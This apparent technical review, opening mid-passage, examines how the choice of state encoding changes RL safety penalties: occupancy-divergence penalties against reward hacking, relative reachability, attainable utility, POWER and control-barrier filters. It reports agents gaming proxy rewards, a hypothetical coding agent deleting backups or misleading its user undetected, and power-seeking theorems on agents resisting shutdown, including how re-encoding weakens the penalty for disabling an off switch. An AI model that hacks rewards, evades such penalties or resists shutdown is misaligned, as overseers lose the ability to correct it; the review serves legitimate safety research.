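E_μ[ ln(1 + e^(−d)) ] + E_ν[ ln(1 + e^d) ].

The minimum is at d = ln(μ/ν), so the average of e^d − 1 over the agent's visits estimates χ². The algorithm subtracts an amount proportional to e^d from each reward, trains the policy on the result, and repeats.

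A discriminator that always outputs zero doesn't distinguish between the policies at all, and has a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Liu and colleagues found that in the original code, the loss in the traffic simulation stayed around 1.4. When they trained the discriminator for longer in each round, the loss fell below 0.2, and the agent spent less time in state-action pairs that the reference never visits. The original traffic results are therefore weak evidence about occupancy divergence itself. The glucose results are stronger, because Laidlaw and colleagues found that the discriminator's output there matched the exact log-ratio well.

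The estimated divergence probably becomes more sensitive to the encoding as the discriminator improves, which is a drawback if the encoding is poor. A weak discriminator treats states it can't distinguish as one state, in effect using a coarser encoding. A stronger one can also distinguish states by irrelevant details.

### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. Two were the traffic and glucose environments. In the third, an agent set lockdown levels in a simulated pandemic, with a proxy that left out political costs. In the fourth, a robot watered tomatoes in a gridworld where standing in one square made all of them look watered. In the fifth, a chatbot trained on the scores of a small reward model, and a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best coefficient for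 each method.

| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| State-only occupancy χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
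| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

For glucose, the action penalty prevented the disaster but left the patient slightly worse off than the reference policy did. The state-action occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. Replacing χ² with KL gave similar results for glucose (−48.9) but much worse ones for the tomatoes (6.86).

These figures overstate how well all the methods perform, because choosing the best coefficient requires the true reward. In the traffic environment, halving the best coefficient for the state-action penalty made the results vary enormously between seeds, and halving it again brought the hacking back, with a median of −54.35.

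The state-only penalty barely improved on the reference in traffic. The theorem holds for state-only occupancy if the rewards don't depend on the action, but Liu and colleagues point out that the agent's action in this simulation is acceleration, which the true reward includes. Dropping the actions therefore discarded information relevant to the reward. The choice of coefficients may also have contributed. The next smaller coefficient gave −42.24, so a value in between might have done better than −2.18. With KL, the state-only penalty reached −1.34, close to the state-action version's −1.25.

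### Copies, splits and logs

Relabelling and smooth changes of coordinates leave the occupancy divergence unchanged, for the same reasons as with a KL penalty. The units can still affect how well a discriminator learns, because networks are sensitive to the scale of their inputs. Finer time steps are less of a problem than for action penalties, because the shares of time don't change if the discount factor is converted and each action runs for its full original length.

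For duplicate actions and split states, suppose the modeller replaces an entry x with several copies j. Its term in the χ² sum becomes

[ μ(x)² / ν(x) ] × Σ μ(j|x)² / ν(j|x),

where μ(j|x) and ν(j|x) are the shares of the entry's time that the agent and the reference give to copy j. The second factor is 1 if these shares are the same and larger otherwise, so splitting can only raise the divergence. If the reference uses k copies equally and the agent uses one, the factor is k. KL divergence grows only by the logarithm of k in this case. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² because it penalises visits that are rare under the reference much more heavily, but this also makes it more sensitive to splits.

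Duplicate actions therefore have no effect if the agent uses them in the reference's proportions, or if the designer leaves actions out of the comparison. Leaving actions out doesn't help with split states. Suppose a reference robot goes round the vase half the time and never breaks it afterwards, the discount factor is 0.9, and the shards can form ten patterns. In the free split, the reference rearranges the shards at random at every step.

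| State-only χ² from the reference | Always go round | Always break, patterns as in the reference | Always break, keep one pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.9 | not applicable |
| Chance split | 0.9 | 0.9 | not applicable |
| Chosen split | 0.9 | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| Free split | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.6 |

The chance split is harmless because the robot does not influence the pattern. In the other two splits, a robot that always produces the same pattern receives a far larger penalty than one that varies it, even though the vase is equally broken in both cases.

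In this example the extra penalty falls on the harmful choice, but it could just as easily fall on the safe one. Suppose the modeller records which of ten corners the robot waits in after going round the vase, and the reference policy uses all ten equally. A robot that always waits in the same corner then has a divergence of 17.1, compared with 0.9 for one that breaks the vase. With λ = 0.3 and the true reward, always waiting in the same corner scores −0.34 and breaking the vase scores −0.28, so a robot that can only learn fixed routes breaks the vase.

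An action logger records past actions in the state, so comparing states means comparing whole histories. Suppose a robot reaches its charger by moving five squares right and five up, in any of 252 possible orders. If the reference policy picks an order at random and the agent always uses the same one, both are at the charger after ten steps, and their positions no longer differ. With a logger, the agent's state at the charger is 252 times as likely under its own policy as under the reference. Leaving actions out of the comparison also no longer removes the effect of duplicate actions, because the log records which copy the agent used.

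In a deterministic world with a fixed starting state, a logger also removes the difference between the two kinds of KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if only one sequence of actions leads to each state, the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the action KLs. A designer who switched to occupancy KL to avoid penalising harmless detours would end up with the same penalty as before. Real systems often contain partial logs. In the glucose simulation, the agent's observations include earlier glucose readings and insulin doses. Past doses help predict future glucose, so removing all of this history would not be a harmless re-encoding.

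### Chatbots and agents

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole reply. Both policies receive the same prompts, so the prompt's probability cancels in μ/ν, leaving only the ratio of the reply probabilities. Action and occupancy divergence are therefore equal for both KL and χ², so the table has a single χ² result for the chatbot.

If the engineer treats each token as an action, the state is the text so far, which is a complete action log, so the two KL penalties again agree. The result doesn't extend to χ² divergence, which compounds over the tokens in a reply instead of adding up. For example, two independent tokens with a χ² divergence of 1 each have a joint divergence of 3.

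Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and occupancy penalties to diverge for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. With KL, they diverge when the state describes the world outside the transcript. If the engineer defines the state as the full transcript, including the user's messages and the tools' outputs, the penalties still agree because the probabilities of those messages and outputs cancel in the ratio.

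Suppose a coding agent's state is the set of files on a server. Many sequences of commands produce the same files, so the agent can switch between them without penalty, but deleting the backups still puts it in a state that the reference policy rarely visits. Because this state leaves out what the user believes, a state-only comparison would not penalize an agent that began to mislead the user about its work without changing any files.

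### Gridworlds where no coefficient works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether an occupancy penalty could pick out the right policy. In each of four gridworlds, they trained a reference policy in a safe version of the world and froze it. They also trained a hacking policy on the observed reward and a good policy on the true reward. They then estimated the occupancy measures of all three policies from 1,000 runs and checked whether any positive coefficient λ gave the good policy a higher penalised score than the other two.

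Write J for a policy's observed return and D for its divergence from the frozen policy. If the hacking policy has the highest observed return and the frozen policy the lowest, a suitable λ exists only if

D(hacking) / D(good) > [ J(hacking) − J(frozen) ] / [ J(good) − J(frozen) ].

If hacking gains three times as much observed reward as good behaviour, it must be more than three times as far from the reference. The table gives the percentage of ten seeds for which some λ worked. The "soft" policies are more likely to choose actions with higher estimated value, and the "greedy" policies choose a random action 5% of the time and the best action otherwise.

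| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Even these percentages are generous, because each seed could have its own λ. But the test is stricter than the theorem, because a penalty that fails the test could still lead to a policy that improves on the reference without matching the good one.

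The encoding could produce failures like these. Suppose hacking gains three times as much as good behaviour, and √χ² is 4 for the hacking policy and 1 for the good one, so some λ works. Now add to the state an irrelevant detail that takes each of two values equally often under the reference policy but always takes the same value under the good policy. If the hacking policy's √χ² stays at 4, the good policy's rises to 1.73, so the ratio falls to 2.3 and no λ works any more.

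Estimating the divergence from a limited number of runs can add to the problem. In Tomato Watering, the tomatoes dry out at random, and ten tomatoes would have 1,024 patterns of wet and dry. Suppose all the patterns were equally likely, and someone recorded the pattern at the same moment in two sets of 1,000 runs of the same policy. About 38% of the visits in the first set would be to patterns that never appeared in the second, so the estimated divergence of the policy from itself would be infinite.

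But the encoding probably isn't the whole explanation. The soft and greedy policies used the same worlds and value estimates, yet the success rate for Box Moving with √χ² went from 0% to 60%. In Rocks and Diamonds, flipping a switch makes the observed reward for a rock ten times that for a diamond, so for the penalty to prevent hacking, the hacking policy may have to be many times further from the reference than the good one. The quality of the reference also matters. In the tomato world of Laidlaw and colleagues, where an occupancy penalty worked very well, the reference was a policy trained on the true reward with 10% random actions added.

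Removing details that don't affect the true reward can also hide hacking. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a punishment cell. The true reward always penalises crossing it, but the observed reward depends on whether a supervisor is present, which happens half the time. Suppose the reference takes the shortcut 10% of the time, and the hacking policy takes it 90% of the time when the supervisor is absent and 10% otherwise. The KL divergence between their choices is 0.88 nats if the state records the supervisor and 0.51 if it doesn't, so leaving the supervisor out hides part of the hacking. Opryshko and colleagues did not vary the encoding in this test, so it is unknown how many of the failures would disappear with a better list of states.

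## Relative reachability and the counting of states

A penalty for side effects compares an agent with its own inaction, whereas an occupancy penalty compares it with a trusted policy. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β d(s; s′) from the agent's reward at every step. Here s is the agent's present state, s′ is the baseline state, where the agent would be if it had done nothing, and d measures how far s is from s′. In the version they recommend, the baseline replaces only the agent's last action with doing nothing, so the agent is penalized for each change once.

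Their candidates for d include two that rest on the reachability of one state from another:

R(x; y) = max E[ γᴺ ].

N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum runs over all policies. A state that the agent can never reach has reachability zero. Without discounting (γ = 1), R is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), so it is high when the agent can't return to the baseline. Its weakness is that every irreversible action costs the maximum of 1, whether the action breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore introduced relative reachability, which is the average loss of reachability over all states:

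d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 ).

The sum runs over every listed state y, and |S| is the number of states in the list.

Unreachability and relative reachability give different results in a small gridworld called Box, where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box sideways and could still push it back. But after pushing it back, the agent would be on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state on either route, and unreachability is 1 for both. On a scale where the short route scores 0 and the long one scores 1, agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0, and agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1. Unreachability fails here partly because of the encoding, since it would also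 distinguish the routes if the baseline counted as restored whenever the box was back in its place.

Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred vases only about twice as much as breaking one. In a room with 100 vases, any given vase is intact in half of the listed combinations of broken and intact vases. Breaking one vase makes that half unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5, as Krakovna and colleagues calculate for a room with two vases. The penalty is 0.75 for breaking two at once and just under 1 for breaking all hundred.

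### The price of a broken vase

Relative reachability counts states, so it depends on how the modeller lists them. Suppose the robot in the vase room has gone round the vase and then breaks it. Doing nothing would have left the robot in state I. In the original model, I is the only one of the three listed states that the robot could have reached before and can't reach now, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/3. Replacing B with k patterns of shards gives the following penalties.

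| Model | Penalty | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance split | (2 − 1/k)/(k + 2) | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Chosen split | k/(k + 2) | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Free split | 1/(k + 2) | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With ten patterns, the list has 12 states. In the free split, the robot can still produce every pattern after breaking the vase, so it has lost only I, and the penalty is 1/12. In the chosen split, the robot could have produced any of the ten patterns, but once it settles on one, it can no longer reach the other nine. These add 9 to the sum, so nine tenths of the penalty comes from lost arrangements of shards. In the chance split, the robot has lost the same nine patterns, but it had only a 10% chance of producing each, so together they add 0.9.

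Unreachability, the cruder measure, is the invariant one in this example. It is 1 in all four models because the robot can't get back to I from any pattern.

If β is fixed, these differences change what the robot does. When β is 3, the penalty for breaking the vase is 1 in the original model. With ten patterns, it is 0.48 in the chance split, 2.5 in the chosen split and 0.25 in the free split. A robot that could gain 0.6 by breaking the vase would leave it alone in the original model but break it in the chance and free splits. The chosen split can instead prevent the robot from breaking things when its task requires it. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent to be able to break eggs if its task is to make an omelette. If the task requires breaking something and doing so is worth 2, the robot does it in the original model but not in the chosen split.

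Recording more detail about the states where the vase is intact makes the robot more careful. If the model includes ten corners where the robot can wait after going round the vase, and the robot can move freely between them, breaking the vase puts ten of 12 states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.83. A detail that splits every state in the same way doesn't change the penalty if the robot can always change that detail back. For example, recording whether a light is on doubles both the number of lost states and the total number of states, so a penalty of 1/3 stays at 1/3.

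### Why adjusting the coefficient is not enough

In the gridworld tests, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight coefficients from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that gave the best true performance. Tuning the coefficient this way would hide a penalty that was too large or too small throughout. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility and adjusts its coefficient while the system runs, which could also correct an overall change of scale.

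Changing the coefficient cannot correct for a re-encoding that affects some objects more than others. Suppose a room has two vases, and the model records ten patterns of shards for vase 1 but only "broken" for vase 2. If both vases start intact, the undiscounted penalties are as follows.

| Record of vase 1's shards | Breaking vase 1 | Breaking vase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance split | 0.17 | 0.09 |
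| Chosen split | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Free split | 0.09 | 0.50 |

A robot that has to break one of the vases is indifferent between them if the model doesn't record the shards. It breaks vase 1 in the free split and vase 2 in the other two. Multiplying the whole penalty by a constant doesn't change any of these choices.

If the state includes a log of the robot's actions, the penalty reflects almost nothing about what those actions did. Suppose a robot in a deterministic world chooses at each of ten steps between waiting and acting. There are 2,047 possible logs, counting the empty one. If the robot acts at the first step, it can never reach the 1,023 logs that begin with waiting, which are about half of the total, so the penalty is 0.50 whatever the action did. If it first acts at the second step, the penalty is 0.25. Breaking a vase therefore gets the same penalty as stepping aside at the same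 step, and the penalty for either is smaller if the robot does it later.

Simple tests of reversibility have the same problem. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) suggests that a language-model agent with access to tools could ask a human before taking an action that it can't undo. If the state consists of the files, the agent can undo a deletion by restoring the file from a backup. If the state also includes a server log that nobody can edit, the agent can't restore the earlier state, and it would have to ask before every action that adds a log entry.

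### Duplicate actions and finer time steps

Duplicate actions do not change relative reachability when it is computed exactly, because R depends on the best policy, and the best available action is equally good whether the list contains one copy of it or 35. An estimate of relative reachability can still depend on the action list. In the gridworld experiments, the agents began by exploring at random and treated one state as unreachable from another until they had made transitions that connected the two. With many copies of "right" in the list, such an agent could take much longer to discover the states to its left.

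Finer time steps change discounted reachability. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. If an engineer divides the same span of time into 100 steps and leaves γ unchanged, the reachability falls to 0.37.

The remedy is to state the discount per second and raise it to the power of the step length in seconds. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds, where a discount of 0.5 per second becomes about 0.98 per step. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, with a discount that decays exponentially with step length. In the example above, rescaling γ this way restores the reachability of 0.90.

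Without this correction, the penalty shifts from permanent losses towards delays. If an action doubles the distance to a state ten steps away, the state's reachability falls by 0.09, about a tenth of the loss if it became unreachable. With 100 steps and the same γ, reachability falls by 0.23, or 63% of the corresponding loss. An agent would then try much harder to avoid moving a chair that it could easily put back.

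The coefficient β needs a separate rule, which depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent receives a penalty at every step while the vase stays broken, so with ten times as many steps the engineer should divide β by ten. In the stepwise version, the agent receives the penalty once, so β should stay the same.

### Danger regions and safety margins

Reachability as control engineers use it depends much less on the encoding. They name a danger region, such as all positions where a drone touches a wall, and work out the states from which a controller can keep the system out of it despite disturbances. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, define the set of safe states using only the system's possible trajectories and a list of those that count as failures. A change of coordinates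 alters how each trajectory is described, but not whether the drone hits the wall. Splitting states doesn't change which situations count as safe either, if the engineer converts the danger region to match. In the vase room, if every pattern of shards counts as dangerous, S and I are safe and the broken states are unsafe in all four models.

To compute the safe set, engineers usually turn this yes-or-no question into a number. They choose a margin function that is positive outside the danger region and zero or negative inside it, then calculate the smallest margin that will occur under the best possible control. A state is safe if the result is positive. Hirsch and colleagues prove that any bounded, continuous function with the right sign gives the same safe set, subject to two conditions often missing from earlier versions of the theorem. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) notes that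 the signed distance to the region can always serve as the margin function.

Discounting can also leave the set of states unchanged. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply future margins by a factor that shrinks exponentially with time. The factor is always positive, so it doesn't change a margin's sign. They point out that an earlier way of discounting only approximated the original set.

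The size of the margin does depend on coordinates, and many safety filters use it. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes filters with a safety threshold that the user sets. Suppose the margin is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and the threshold is 0.5. The filter takes over when even the best manoeuvre would bring the robot within half a metre of the wall. If someone switches the model to feet and keeps the threshold at 0.5, the filter doesn't take over until the robot can't avoid coming within half a foot (about 15 centimetres) of the wall.

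Changing the units can also change which of two dangers counts as nearer. Suppose a robot is 1 metre from a wall, its motor is 20 degrees below overheating, and the margin is the smaller of the two numbers. The wall is then the nearer danger, and the safest action is to back away. If the distance is measured in centimetres instead, it becomes 100, so overheating is nearer and the safest action is to let the motor cool.

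Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, show that the shape of the margin function matters in practice. They learn the function from images people labelled as safe or failed. An ordinary classifier's output jumps at the edge of the danger region, and in a simulated car this led to similarly high safety values for all the actions they sampled. A smoother margin function rated about half of those actions as less safe. On a real robot arm, their method raised the rate of safe task completion from 38% to 80%. The method also used different training data and adjusted the robot's actions instead of switching to a fallback policy, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the smoother margin.

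Their filter lets the margin shrink by at most a fixed proportion at each step. Apart from a small constant that allows for learning errors, this rule is invariant under a linear change of units, but a nonlinear change alters it. For example, a rule might let the margin fall to 81% of its value in one step. If an engineer then measures the margin as squared distance instead of distance, the distance can fall only to 90%.

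The filter then has to choose the safe action closest to the one the robot intended, which requires a distance between actions. In *From Bundles to Backstepping* (de Sa, Ong and Ames, 2025), staying inside a safe set requires no such distance, even for a satellite, whose possible orientations form a curved space. The distance is needed only to choose the smallest correction. For a car, the engineer's weighting of steering against braking determines whether a 5-degree turn of the wheel is a smaller correction than slightly harder braking.

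### Weights on states

Someone has to name the danger region, which Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid because explicit safe regions tend to suit a single task and take a lot of human input. Giving every state equal weight avoids this, but it still assumes something about what people will want. A follow-up by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, makes the assumption explicit. The agent earns extra reward for staying able to complete an unknown future task, which is to reach one of the listed states, each with probability 1/|S|. With a baseline and in a deterministic world, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. If the list contains ten patterns of shards, ten of the twelve possible future tasks require a particular pattern of shards, and only two, reaching S and reaching I, require an intact vase.

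In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues propose giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. This only partly helps. Suppose S, I and B each have a weight of 1/3, and the modeller divides B's weight equally among the ten patterns. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 0.33 in the free split, as in the original model, and 0.36 in the chance split, but 0.63 in the chosen split, because each pattern is still a separate target there and producing one doesn't make up for losing the others. The modeller could solve this by treating the whole set of patterns as a single target, or by giving every pattern a weight of zero if it is certain that nobody will ever want broken shards.

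The weights can also make relative reachability depend on the list of states again. Suppose people rate the listed states one at a time, giving I 10 points and each pattern of shards 1 point. A list with 1,000 patterns then puts 100 times as much total weight on the shards as on I. Attainable utility, which generalises relative reachability from target states to reward functions, also needs a choice of weights.

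A large system would probably have to use a sample of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that the computation needed to naively estimate every reachability grows with the square of the number of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, but choosing the representatives is another way of setting the weights. A sample drawn evenly from the list with ten patterns would contain, on average, five states with a broken vase for every one with the vase intact.

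## Attainable utility, POWER and the dispute over state graphs

To measure attainable utility, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent several auxiliary reward functions alongside its task reward, each standing for a goal other than its own. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |.

The sum runs over the auxiliary reward functions, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could expect under the i-th function if it took action a and then acted only to maximize that function. The agent's reward is reduced by λ times the penalty, divided by a scale, which in the experiments was the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Relative reachability is the special case in which each auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 in a single state and the penalty counts only decreases in Qᵢ.

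An agent that stops people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. To discourage this, Turner and colleagues penalize gains in attainable utility as well as losses. They tested the penalty in five small gridworlds, using auxiliary rewards that assigned each state a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that planned ahead with this penalty avoided the side effect in all five, while one using relative reachability failed in two. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to their baseline and to counting gains, and expect relative reachability to pass with the same changes. In a world where the agent could wedge a crate in a corner, five random reward functions were enough for it to avoid doing so.

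### Carrying rewards along or drawing them again

Suppose the designer of the vase robot assigns auxiliary rewards to S, I and B, and copies B's reward to every pattern of shards when the modeller splits B. Each auxiliary reward then passes the homomorphism test, so its optimal values stay the same and so does the penalty. Duplicate actions don't change the penalty either, because Qᵢ depends on the best available action.

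The result for duplicates assumes that rewards depend only on states, as in the experiments. The formal definition also allows a separate reward for each action in a state. Suppose an agent can never leave a state and has one action there. If the reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the agent gets 0.5 per step on average. If the modeller lists that action 35 times and draws a separate reward for each copy, the agent can pick the best copy and get 0.97 per step on average.

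State splitting causes a similar problem if the designer draws a new random reward for every listed state. Values here are long-run average rewards per step, in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. In the original model, a robot in I that does nothing can still choose later between I and B, so its value is the larger of their two rewards. If it breaks the vase, its value is B's reward. The penalty is the amount by which I's reward exceeds B's, or zero if it doesn't, and this averages 1/6 over uniform draws.

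The same reasoning gives the penalties for the three splits, since the expected best of n uniform draws is n/(n+1).

| Model | Expected penalty for breaking the vase | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Chance split | 1/8 + 1/(24k) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Chosen split | k/(2(k + 2)) | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Free split | 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) | 0.008 | 0.0001 |

With ten patterns in the chosen split, the robot starts with a choice of 11 permanent states, the best of which has an average value of 11/12, and ends up with one state, which has an average value of 1/2. In the free split it can still choose from ten states, so it loses almost nothing. Relative reachability also shrinks in the free split, but only in inverse proportion to the number of patterns, while this penalty shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of that number. The chance split distorts this penalty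 less than it distorts relative reachability, because the average of many random rewards is close to 1/2 however many there are.

Dividing by the scale does not remove the dependence. With many auxiliary functions, the scaled penalty is 0.25 in the original model. With ten patterns, it becomes 0.21 in the chance split, 0.45 in the chosen split and 0.008 in the free split. With Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, a robot that could gain 0.15 by breaking the vase would leave it alone in the original model and the chosen split, but break it in the chance and free splits.

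Turner and colleagues prove invariance under a different kind of re-encoding, a change in the units of the auxiliary rewards. Multiplying these rewards by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the scaled penalty unchanged if the scale is the penalty for some mild action. With the scale they used in their experiments, adding a constant does change the scaled penalty. In the original vase model, it falls from 0.25 to 0.10 when rewards are drawn between 1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1.

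Splitting states can also weaken the incentive to accept being switched off. Suppose a running robot can reach nine positions, while a switched-off robot stays in a single state. If the robot looks far enough ahead to compare the two outcomes, disabling its off switch has an expected penalty of 0.42. If the switched-off robot can still choose among nine colours for its standby light, and the modeller lists each colour as a separate state, the penalty falls to 0.09, because the robot now has as many states to choose from when switched off as when running.

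*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their optimal values differ by at most 1 under any reward function with values between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, optimal values can reach 100, so the penalty for an action that the agent can immediately undo is always comparatively small, however the designer draws the rewards from this range. An action logger removes this protection because the log keeps growing, so the agent can never return to an earlier state.

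### Auxiliary rewards from an encoder

Learning the values of a separate random reward for every state would take far too much experience in a large world. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* therefore tests a different source of auxiliary rewards in SafeLife, a video game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and disturbing green cells is a side effect that does not change its reward.

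The agent first acts at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, trains on the screens from this period to summarise each one as a single number. That number is the only auxiliary reward. The agent spends a million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain from each situation, then trains on the task with the penalty for another 3.9 million steps.

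In four tasks, adding the penalty reduced the agent's side effects to 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of their level without it. The agent with the penalty earned at least as much task reward as the agent without it in three of these tasks, and less in the task where side effects fell to 63%.

Replacing the encoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken screen left side effects unchanged in the fourth task. In the second task, where cells appeared at random, the weighted sum cut side effects by 48%, compared with 61% for the encoder. Letting the encoder summarise a screen with more numbers usually made side effects worse, probably because rewards based on more numbers were harder to learn. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one also usually made side effects worse, although more rewards had helped in the small gridworlds. The paper does not explain this difference.

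An encoder should cope better with split states than independent random rewards do, because it tends to give similar screens similar numbers. If the long-run rewards for the ten patterns of shards all lie within 0.01 of each other, the penalty for breaking the vase is within 0.01 of what it would be with one broken state. But how alike two screens look does not always show whether they differ in anything important. The encoder was trained on brightness values, so recolouring the game could change the auxiliary reward without changing the rules. Duplicate actions could change it too, because they affect which screens an agent sees when it acts at random. The experiments did not vary the colours or the action list, so the size of these effects is unknown.

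*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* extends the penalty from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions. The extended penalty is invariant under a re-encoding only if the scoring function gives the same scores before and after, so a designer would have to check this for each scoring function.

### POWER and the number of terminal states

POWER applies a similar idea to states instead of actions. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as

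POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[ V*(s) − R(s) ],

where V*(s) is the optimal value of s under the reward function R, and the expectation runs over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, where POWER becomes the expected long-run average reward.

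Because POWER is an average of optimal values, it behaves like attainable utility under re-encoding. Duplicate actions have no effect, and neither does state splitting if the modeller carries the reward distribution over to the split states. If the modeller instead draws an independent reward for each listed state, POWER changes. In the vase room, with uniform rewards and γ close to 1, state I has a POWER of 0.67 and state B has 0.50. In the free split with ten patterns, these values rise to 0.92 and 0.91.

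State I still ranks higher, because a robot there can break the vase later. The order can reverse when each of two choices rules out the other's outcomes. Alexander Turner, first author on the papers that introduced attainable utility and POWER, illustrates this with a small graph. From the start, an agent can go down to a terminal state, which it can never leave, or go right, where it can choose among three terminal states. If γ is close to 1, only the terminal rewards matter. With an independent draw for each terminal state's reward, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal for 3/4 of draws.

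Suppose the modeller splits the lower state into k variants. If the agent can choose among them, going right is optimal for only 3/(3 + k) of reward draws. If chance picks the variant, going down is worth the average of the k rewards, and splitting makes going right optimal for more draws. For uniform rewards, the fraction is 7/8 − 1/(8k).

| Variants of the lower state | Right is optimal, agent chooses the variant | Right is optimal, chance picks the variant |
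|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 83% |
| 10 | 23% | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 87.5% |

A million extra states can therefore make the agent almost certain to go down if it controls which of them it reaches, or somewhat more likely to go right if it doesn't.

Turner and colleagues prove their main theorems without assuming independent rewards. They take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and count how many of these reassignments make each action optimal. Under suitable conditions, if the terminal states reachable after one action include a copy of those reachable after another, at least as many reassignments favour the first action as the second. From this they conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid being switched off, since a model often represents being off as one terminal state and being on as access to many.

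The theorem holds for every starting reward function, but the count still treats all the listed states alike. In Turner's graph, if the terminal rewards all differ, the share of reassignments that favour going right is again 3/(3 + k). Most of these reassigned functions give different rewards to variants that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some reassignments may be more likely in practice than others.

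They also point out that POWER is sensitive to the distribution. If the only possible reward function gives 1 in the off state and 0 elsewhere, the off state has the highest possible POWER. An online post, *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies*, raises this as an objection to the definition, since any state can be given the highest POWER in the same way.

### The action logger

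The argument over whether this sensitivity matters took place mainly in online discussions around 2021. A commenter called ofer gave the example of a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, it acts as an action logger and turns the state graph into a tree. If the same number of actions is available at each step, every state has an identical tree of possible futures. Every state then has the same POWER when rewards are independent and identically distributed.

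With an action logger, even being switched off may not reduce the average reward a robot can attain. Suppose a robot chooses between two commands at each step, and the logger records them whether or not the robot's motors are connected. Over the next ten steps, there are 1,024 possible additions to the log in either case. If the model ends there and each final state has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best available reward averages 0.999 for both the working robot and the disconnected one.

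Turner objected that such a logger is supernatural, because it keeps recording an agent's choices after someone has blown the agent up. An ordinary security camera would stop detecting the agent's influence at that point, and the usual reasons for avoiding destruction would apply again. ofer replied that someone could seal the agent's motors in a box instead of destroying the agent. The agent could then still make choices and leave traces of them inside the box, but couldn't affect anything outside.

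ofer also argued that a detailed enough physical model already contains a log. If a state gives the position of every atom, and the laws of motion are deterministic and reversible, the present state determines the past. Two different sequences of actions then lead to different states, unless some of the actions had exactly the same effects. This makes the action logger more than a trick, because a modeller could add one simply by describing the world in more detail.

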